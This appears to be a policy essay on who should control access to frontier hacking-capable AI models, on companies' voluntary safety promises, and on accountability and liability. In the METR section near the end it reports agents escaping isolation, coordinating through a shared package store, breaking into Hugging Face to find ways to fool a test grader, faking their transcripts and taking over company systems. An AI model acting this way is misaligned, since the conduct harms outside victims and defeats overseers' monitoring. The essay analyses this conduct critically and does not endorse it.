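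When a programme admits the makers of widely used software, people outside it benefit too. A repair to Linux protects a clinic in Bolivia as well as a bank in New York, provided the clinic installs it. But Linux's developers can't repair a local hospital's badly configured network or a records system that only one country uses. The organisations that run such systems often have the fewest security staff, and strict entry requirements are hardest for them to meet. AlgeriaTech, a news site, advised Algerian security teams that they could apply for OpenAI's middle tier but most would need 12 to 24 months to prepare for the top one.

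Companies can reach some of these defenders without giving them the model itself. OpenAI works through 16 security firms with existing customers around the world, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that business customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs. A user who sees only the list has much less opportunity to use the model for an attack. This is the most promising way to widen access, though a small hospital still has to afford the product.

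Scarcity can also be profitable. Axios observed that selective access let both companies make money from hacking tools while keeping the tools from criminals, as both companies considered stock market listings. After the free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest version at $8 and $40, about two-thirds less. Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales, so it didn't simply hold the model back to keep the price high. Still, a company that warns of an emergency should not charge defenders extra because of it.

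Restricting access is still worthwhile when open-weight models will soon catch up, if defenders use a head start of several months to make repairs. The restrictions won't keep the capability from attackers for good, so the company must widen access as its lead shrinks. Once criminals have an equivalent tool, keeping a hospital out doesn't protect anyone.

### Four ways to decide

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Fairness | Risk of abuse |
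|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Potentially within hours | Knows the model best, but not every applicant's needs | Outsiders can't compare decisions | Favouring customers and suppliers |
| The company, under published criteria | Two days to several weeks at Anthropic | The same, with documents from applicants | The same rules for all, though large organisations meet them more easily | Rewriting or bending the rules |
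| An independent panel | Probably weeks | Can include security, medical and foreign experts | Can weigh need and hear appeals | Influence from whoever appoints or pays it |
| A government licence | The June ban took effect in a day and lasted 18 | Has secret intelligence about attackers | Answers to its own voters, not to foreigners | Political favours or punishment |

The entries for the panel are guesses, since no panel has yet decided who gets access to a frontier model. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually run large security projects, which could include decisions about access.

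A government has a better claim than a company to decide what risks its citizens should bear. But it can easily use its power over access for other ends. Before the Mythos launch, the American government had tried to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A judge blocked the move while the case continued. There is no evidence that this dispute caused the June ban, but an unexplained order against the same company was bound to raise suspicion. Anthropic itself accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set by law.

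### A hospital network asks for access

Imagine a network of twelve hospitals that serves two million people in a country with no Glasswing member. It has three security specialists and an old patient records system, and it has faced recent break-in attempts. It wants access to Mythos so it can find weaknesses before criminals do.

**The company alone.** In spring 2026, the hospital network would have had to compete with some of the world's largest companies in lobbying Anthropic for access. An attack on the network could affect two million people, a fiftieth of the number Anthropic estimated for most of the organisations it added in June. The maker of the network's records software might have been given access if enough hospitals elsewhere used the same program. Anthropic could have made an exception in an afternoon, but if it refused, the hospitals would have had no right to an explanation.

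By December, a hospital network with a paid account could apply for Defense Access, Anthropic's basic tier, under published criteria. It would submit its business registration, describe its security work, and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The login rules become stricter from 15 December, which could exclude a hospital with older equipment.

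This tier would let the three specialists investigate attacks and confirm whether suspected flaws are real. To stage a full attack on its own network, the hospital would probably have to hire a testing firm that has separate approval from Anthropic. Anthropic aims to review such firms within two weeks but says demand is causing delays. The firm would then need about another week to get permission to serve clients. If Anthropic refuses the hospital, the hospital can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic would again make the decision.

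An independent panel could weigh the danger to patients and the lack of other help, as well as the number of people affected. It might approve defensive access at once and let a testing firm carry out riskier work under supervision. But if the panel met once a month, the hospital could lose four weeks of a head start that might last only six months, so one member should be able to grant temporary access between meetings.

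**Government licensing.** The hospital's own government can't license a model that an American company runs on American servers. An American licence would leave the decision to officials who have no duty to the hospital's patients. During the June ban, the hospital could not have used Mythos 5, and American organisations regained access first. But a government's intelligence agency might know that an applicant was a front for criminals, or that spies had already entered its network.

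Published criteria serve this hospital best because it would know what to prepare and could get a useful answer within days. An independent panel should hear appeals and settle cases that the criteria handle badly. A government should be able to stop access when it has evidence of a specific danger, but it should give the company its reasons in confidence and lift the order by a fixed date unless a court extends it. The company also needs to be able to suspend an account immediately if it sees an attack.

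Even with access, the three specialists would still have to repair the weaknesses the model found. If it found 300 and they could repair ten a week, the work would take about seven months. They would have to start with the flaws that could interrupt treatment. Two extra engineers might help them more than a higher access tier.

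## Do voluntary promises hold?

Anthropic's published criteria for access help a hospital only as long as Anthropic follows them, and the company can change them at any time. Most promises that frontier developers have made to the public have the same weakness, because they are voluntary and a company that breaks one faces a penalty only if some other law applies.

### What the companies promised

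The White House obtained the first major set of promises in 2023. Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple the following year. They promised to:

1. test models inside and outside the company for dangers such as weapons, hacking and loss of control
2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and one another
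3. protect the weights of unreleased models
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images
6. publish what their models can do, where they fall short, and which uses suit them
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. help to apply AI to society's greatest problems, such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

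In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. The other eight were missing from the list ten months after the deadline, though some may have published documents that METR didn't count.

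The newest promise followed the break-ins of summer 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five were chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, each company should have four layers of control:

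1. internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
4. an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. The detailed account in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) mentions no obligation for a company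 to publish its auditor's findings, or to have an auditor by any particular date.

Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of these practices. OpenAI had a mechanism to isolate its models from the web before July, but its agents got past it on the way to Hugging Face. A company could therefore honour most of the Accord without changing anything. The exception is the promise that models won't hack into other people's systems, which concerns results rather than practices, so any new break-in by a model would violate it.

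Outsiders can at least read the Accord. Three weeks earlier, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish a different voluntary framework, under which the federal government reviews frontier models. Outsiders cannot tell whether the parties are keeping a promise if its text is secret.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the 2023 promises. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and looked for evidence in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

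The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, which caps the average at 21%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

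The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-made audio and images. Half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images, and most of these got full scores because they couldn't break the promise. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

A score based on public documents can be too low or too high. A company may guard its weights well and not say so, since the signatories had not promised to publish their security measures and had some reason not to. It may also publish a good policy and ignore it. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting images of abuse. Readers of OpenAI's website in July 2026 could not have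 learned there about the posts on the German wiki or the break-in at the Medicare portal.

Such a score also cannot show that a promise changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future promises specify what evidence would show they had been kept, and that companies report back after, say, six months. For the Accord, each company would report by the end of March 2027, naming its auditor and its board committee and describing what they found.

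The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, partly addresses this problem by sending companies a questionnaire and asking independent experts to grade the answers along with public documents. In its December 2025 index, the best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. A questionnaire can reveal unpublished internal rules, such as how a company protects whistleblowers. But the graders still have to rely on the company's own account of those rules, and a single letter grade combines whether a company keeps its promises with whether the promises are any good.

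### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework of September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The promise covered deployment as well as development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that left out the promise.

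Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were much vaguer in practice than on paper. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research institute RAND considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and thinks achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

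Behind these reasons is the familiar argument that a company that holds back will lose ground to less careful rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states this openly and adds that a company that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

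Anthropic's argument holds only if a pause makes the rival much more dangerous. Suppose a careful company's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and a careless rival's have a 3% chance, for a total of about 4%. If the careful company pauses, and the rival gains its customers and speeds up until its own risk is 3.5%, the total risk still falls. The pause backfires only if the rival's risk rises above about 4%. Nobody can measure these risks, so the argument depends on a guess. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

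The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits Anthropic to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing catastrophic risk and Anthropic has yet to match them. The policy makes no such commitment when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the public has most reason to fear. Under the February wording, a model counts as highly capable if it could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic announced in November that it had met a similar threshold. Because OpenAI's models are about as strong, Anthropic could hardly claim the clear lead that would oblige it to delay.

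Anthropic has replaced the old rule with risk reports and a list of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments." It grades its own progress on the goals and had met two of them by April. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

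The change also fits badly with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. That promise had no exception for careless rivals. But each company sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic could reply that it now judges a model's risk by how much the model adds to the danger from other companies' models.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

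OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams each look after one kind of danger. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Critics worry that no single team now sees all the risks together.

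Reorganising a company doesn't break a promise to assess risks, provided somebody still does the work. But some dangers span more than one subject, such as an agent that is good at both hacking and AI research. OpenAI's history also gives outsiders a reason to ask whether somebody still does the work. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved that team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. The Accord's second layer is an internal team that checks all the controls, so OpenAI should now be able to say which team that is.

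Better evidence for OpenAI's framework came the same month. On 8 August, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on its Astra model to add stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, at which the framework requires strong safeguards even during development. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the extra monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

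OpenAI did slow down in the middle of a race, at some expense, when its own rule required it. The pause was partial and short, and it followed a very public accident at the company, so it is weak evidence about whether a company would stop for a year. It does undermine the idea that competition makes it impossible for a single company to pause. Yet OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework just as a model approached the framework's highest level. A revision at that point would be welcome if it made the rules stricter, but would look like an attempt to escape them if it made them looser.

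### When is changing a promise a breach?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that a promise binds because it gives someone an assurance they want. If you have knowingly led me to count on you, you must do what you said unless I release you. A good reason to change your mind isn't enough, just as a tenant can't end a lease merely because he has found a cheaper flat.

The public can't release a company from a promise, because nobody represents the public in that decision. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and neither represents people outside the company. Yet some of those people may have relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. An engineer may have joined the company because of it, and a legislator may have thought a law was less urgent.

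Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document. Since October 2024, the policy had also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic admitted the danger and urged the government to act. This is fair, but it means Anthropic had promised less than many readers thought. When a company can rewrite a rule at will, it is only stating its current plans and promising to announce any changes.

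A change looks like honest revision if the company announces it before the old rule would have applied, if the reason is something it couldn't have known earlier, and if the new rule protects the same people about as well. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its policy that makes it possible to judge several cases:

- In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It had broken the rule, but trivially, and it had a decent argument that rushed tests are worse.
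- In May 2025, it narrowed the group of thieves that its stricter level of security had to stop, leaving out sophisticated insiders. It put that level into effect for the first time the same month. Anthropic explained why it thought insiders mattered less, but a company that loosens a rule just before having to meet it should expect suspicion.
- In February 2026, it dropped the pause before any model had forced one. The vagueness of the thresholds was a real discovery. Competition and slow governments were not, since coping with them was much of the point of promising to pause. And the new rule offers nothing in the case of a close and careless rival.

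The February change was open and well explained, but it broke an assurance that people had good reason to rely on. Not every change has loosened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Companies could make future revisions easier to trust by giving six months' notice before loosening a rule and keeping the old rule for any model already in training.

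### How a promise becomes enforceable

Three kinds of American law can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The oldest is the ban on deceiving consumers. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. For years it has used this rule against companies that break their own privacy policies. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled charges that it had told users their messages would disappear, even though recipients could easily save them.

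An AI company that advertises outside testing that never happened would run the same risk. The rule works less well for promises about the future, because a company that sincerely meant to pause and later changed its mind didn't deceive anyone when it made the promise. It is also designed to protect customers, so it does little for a patient whose hospital suffers an attack.

California's SB 53 bans misleading statements and also requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore holds a company to its commitments only until the company revises them. Even so, companies have a reason to promise less in these frameworks, or to make their most ambitious promises in other documents. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents,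 and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose. Both companies have better-known frameworks, which California may not be able to enforce.

Investors have stronger rights than the public. A company that sells shares must not mislead buyers about anything important to them, and buyers in a first stock market listing can sue over a false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive. Anthropic's November 2026 filings about its research threshold fall under these rules, which may explain why they were more careful than the "not yet" in its August risk report. The rules can also cover safety claims. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the first of two crashes that together killed 346 people.

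But securities law encourages companies to disclose risks rather than reduce them. Courts usually dismiss vague statements such as "we are committed to safety" as sales talk. According to Basu, Anthropic's prospectus told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning protects a company against the complaint that it hid the danger, but doesn't commit it to reducing that danger.

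### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries have tried to govern themselves. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on safety and pollution that every member of its main trade association had to adopt. At first, the association did not require outside inspections, and it expelled nobody for ignoring the codes.

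Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on some 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. Companies with more to hide may have joined to improve their reputations. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants.

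In a separate study, however, the same two researchers found that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and hurts its workers, whereas most pollution drifts to the neighbours. If so, AI companies' promises are most likely to hold where failure hurts the company itself, as with theft of its model weights, and less likely to protect outsiders such as the owner of a German wiki.

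King and Lenox could test the programme only because a 1986 law required manufacturers to report every year how much of about 300 toxic chemicals each plant released. The law set no limit on releases, but the government published the figures. When the first ones came out, the companies named in them lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value in a day, according to the economist James Hamilton. Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, though some of the fall came from other laws and new ways of estimating. The published figures also let anyone compare a company's promises with its reported releases. A similar register for AI would be harder to build, because an AI company can't report a break-in it hasn't detected, whereas a plant manager can work out how much solvent is missing.

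Nuclear power is the best example of successful self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every operator of a nuclear plant belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. Chief executives hear one another's grades at an annual meeting, and good grades lower a plant's insurance premiums. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002, largely because they shut down less often.

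The inspectors were backed by a regulator that could close plants. For years the institute urged the owner of the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, to improve, with little success. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant because operators had been sleeping at the controls. The institute then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the two top executives soon left. Inspections by colleagues also miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the pressure.

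| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators | AI companies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who could cause a disaster takes part | No | Yes | No: six American companies signed the Accord, and no Chinese developer did |
| Experts from outside the company inspect it | No | Yes, about every two years | Promised in the Accord, and begun at some companies |
| A bad result costs the company something | Rarely | Yes: premiums, standing among peers and the regulator's attention | Rarely |
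| The public can compare companies | Yes, through the register | Partly: the institute's grades are confidential | No |
| Members compete with one another | Yes | Very little | Fiercely |

Competition is the hardest difference to overcome. Most utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a reactor. They also shared the cost of failure, because American law makes every operator contribute if an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. The contribution is currently more than $150 million for each reactor an operator runs. AI companies have a weaker shared interest, since a disaster at one would bring strict laws for all of them.

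The Accord gives each company its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. At one of their regular meetings, the six signatories could agree to let every auditor run the same set of staged break-ins, then share and publish the results. They could do this without a new law or revealing how they train their models.

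## How can outsiders hold a company to account?

Under the White House Accord, auditors will report their findings to company boards, where water utilities and hospitals have no seat. These organizations need someone independent who can question the companies on their behalf.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament or a single journalist, and it needn't impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, may only be able to criticise a government agency, but parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

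By this definition, a company that publishes a system card is transparent but not accountable, because it chooses what to discuss and readers can't make it answer follow-up questions. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, also distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A company with the virtue explains itself willingly, but the public needs a mechanism that can make a company explain itself when it doesn't want to.

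### What each forum can do

| Forum | What it can see | What it can compel | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Reports the law requires, and answers to their requests | In the EU, information and access to a model | Fines, and in the EU a model's withdrawal from sale |
| Courts | Evidence relevant to a case | Documents and testimony | Damages and orders |
| Third-party evaluators | What the company agrees to show them | Nothing | A published judgement |
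| Government testers | Public models, and others that companies submit | Usually nothing | Published results and advice to ministers |
| Whistleblowers | The part of the company they work in | Nothing | Nothing, but they can alert the others |
| Journalists | Public records, and what their sources tell them | Nothing | Bad publicity |
| Researchers | Public models, and traces that agents leave online | Nothing | Published findings |
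| Parliaments | Government papers and witnesses' evidence | Witnesses and documents in their own country | New laws |
| Investors | Company filings | Accurate information when they buy shares | Lawsuits, votes and the sale of their shares |

The forums with the most power usually learn from the others that something has happened. A court can order a company to hand over its logs, but only after somebody sues. The volunteers who ran the German wiki could not sue a company they had not identified, and it was two researchers with no power over OpenAI who found out where the posts came from. The EU's AI Office comes closest to combining all three abilities, since it can request information before anyone complains and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Its weakness is that nobody has settled whether its powers cover unreleased models.

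### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Evaluators cannot compel a company to do anything, but a company that cooperates can show them a great deal. In July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to examine how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

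The investigators read or searched more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They had planned a single two-day visit, but when METR pointed out in its drafts that the evidence had gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much fuller set of transcripts.

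METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had left one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their reason was a strange one:

1. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved they had got in.
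2. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw.
3. Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. But they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way.
4. They looked for ways to fool the grader, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked.

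As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on the grader that the agents were trying to get past when they attacked another company. The agents' reasoning showed they knew the attack was outside their task.

This account is much more useful than a statement that some agents escaped. Even without a theory of the models' goals, other developers can check their own tests for impossible tasks and look for shared storage that agents could use to communicate.

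METR also found that some agents had learned to fake their records, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes METR noticed were all small trials, but more skilful ones would be harder to notice. Agents also took over parts of OpenAI's systems between 13 July and 20 July, when OpenAI copied the messages for METR. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages, but can't rule it out.

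Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR saw no sign that it lied but was not confident it would have caught a lie. A second team using another company's model could check the main findings if OpenAI gave that team the same data.

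### How independent can an invited investigator be?

The investigation covered events only from 26 June, so it missed the last posts on the German wiki by four days. OpenAI told METR that it chose that date because a model first gained administrator access to the package store that day. METR had also agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, the question most likely to have led it to the wiki. METR notes in a footnote that several researchers told it the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Reuters reported the wiki posts nine days after METR published its report.

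Nothing in METR's report suggests that OpenAI picked the date to hide the wiki. But an investigator who accepts a company's dates can't tell whether the company chose them to hide something.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a description of the scope and terms. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning and cut some details of how it had trained the main model involved. METR states that the report marks any other removals that were important to its conclusions.

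METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors are this frank. Good intentions can't remove the conflict, because METR needs companies to keep inviting it, even though it receives no income from OpenAI.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, decides what to examine and can demand records and testimony. An airline can't turn it away or edit its report. The board can't fine anyone and only makes recommendations, so an investigator can do useful work without the power to punish, but it does need the right to enter a company and decide what to examine.

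After OpenAI admitted the attack, METR proposed that companies log all such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, The Decoder reported. A law could require companies to let in an investigator after a serious incident and let the investigator choose which dates to examine. Without such a law, evaluators can at least publish the questions a company ruled out. METR did this, so readers in August could see that nobody independent had examined the weeks before 26 June.

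### Employees who speak up

OpenAI's employees could learn about the wiki without an invitation. Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report dangers, and from using contracts to silence them. Critics call the protection too narrow, and it is limited in several ways.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the training computers running might be the first to see AI agents writing on a stranger's website, but the law would not protect her. It also excludes contractors. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

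The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Thousands of posts on a programmers' wiki would be hard to fit into either category. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

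Finally, SB 53 protects a report only if it goes to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It therefore did not protect the employees who told Reuters about the wiki, and it would not cover a post on social media. Fortune (2026) reported that in September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety.

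These limits have a purpose, because a company couldn't function if any employee could publish its secrets whenever they disagreed with a decision. But the law could protect anyone who works on a model, including contractors, when they report to the attorney general, without exposing secrets to the public. European law is broader. Its whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protect contractors and former staff. They also allow someone to go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

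OpenAI's whistleblowing policy dates from January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect. The law requires a large developer to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, to update them every month on what it has done, and to show the reports to its officers and directors each quarter. Internal reporting helps when senior managers don't know about a problem, but much less when they know and prefer silence, as employees alleged in the wiki case. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox revealed it.

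The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps nationwide. It would cover contractors and protect people who tell Congress or a federal agency about a serious danger, even if the company had broken no law. Someone who lost a job for doing so could get it back, with double the lost pay. The bill would still not protect people who talk to journalists.

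### Negligence and strict liability

People harmed by a model can sue the company without waiting for a regulator to act. To win a negligence case, they generally must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused them harm of a kind the law compensates.

METR's findings would help Hugging Face show a lack of reasonable care, since the package store was apparently never designed to keep its users apart. Hugging Face would find it harder to prove harm that a court would compensate, because American courts often refuse negligence damages for financial losses, such as the cost of staff who spend a week investigating an intrusion, when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The German wiki's volunteers, who lost some evenings deleting posts, would have almost no claim. A patient injured because a model disabled her hospital's equipment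 would have a much stronger claim than Hugging Face.

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply a version of the *Rylands* rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with explosives. Such an activity must be uncommon and carry a high risk of serious harm even when people do it carefully.

An AI company would find it awkward to fight negligence and strict liability claims at once. Kai Chen of OpenAI blamed the incidents partly on missing security controls. If better controls would have prevented the incidents, strict liability is unlikely to apply, because the activity would not be dangerous if done with enough care, but OpenAI's failure to have those controls looks like negligence. If OpenAI argued instead that no precaution could have worked, it would be close to describing an abnormally dangerous activity, which is subject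 to strict liability.

### A break-in that nobody intended

A person who did what the agents did at Hugging Face could go to prison. The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor can't charge software, so they would have to prove that someone at the company meant the break-in to happen. OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw in the test program, which is good evidence that nobody there meant it to.

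Intent would be easier to argue if managers knew that an agent had broken into ten companies and ran it again with the same internet access, because a prosecutor could say they knew it would break in again. But even gross carelessness isn't the same as intending to enter someone else's computer. Victims who sue under the same law must also show intent.

One way around this problem is a "failure to prevent" offence, an option the Australian government is considering, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Britain and Australia already have such an offence for bribery. If someone working for a company pays a bribe for its benefit, the company is guilty unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. In an equivalent offence for AI, the prosecution would have to prove that the company's agent broke into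 the victim's systems, and the company would then have to prove that it had taken proper precautions. The company holds the logs and knows how it set up the test, so it can explain them better than the victim can.

### Misleading claims and a lawsuit to stop development

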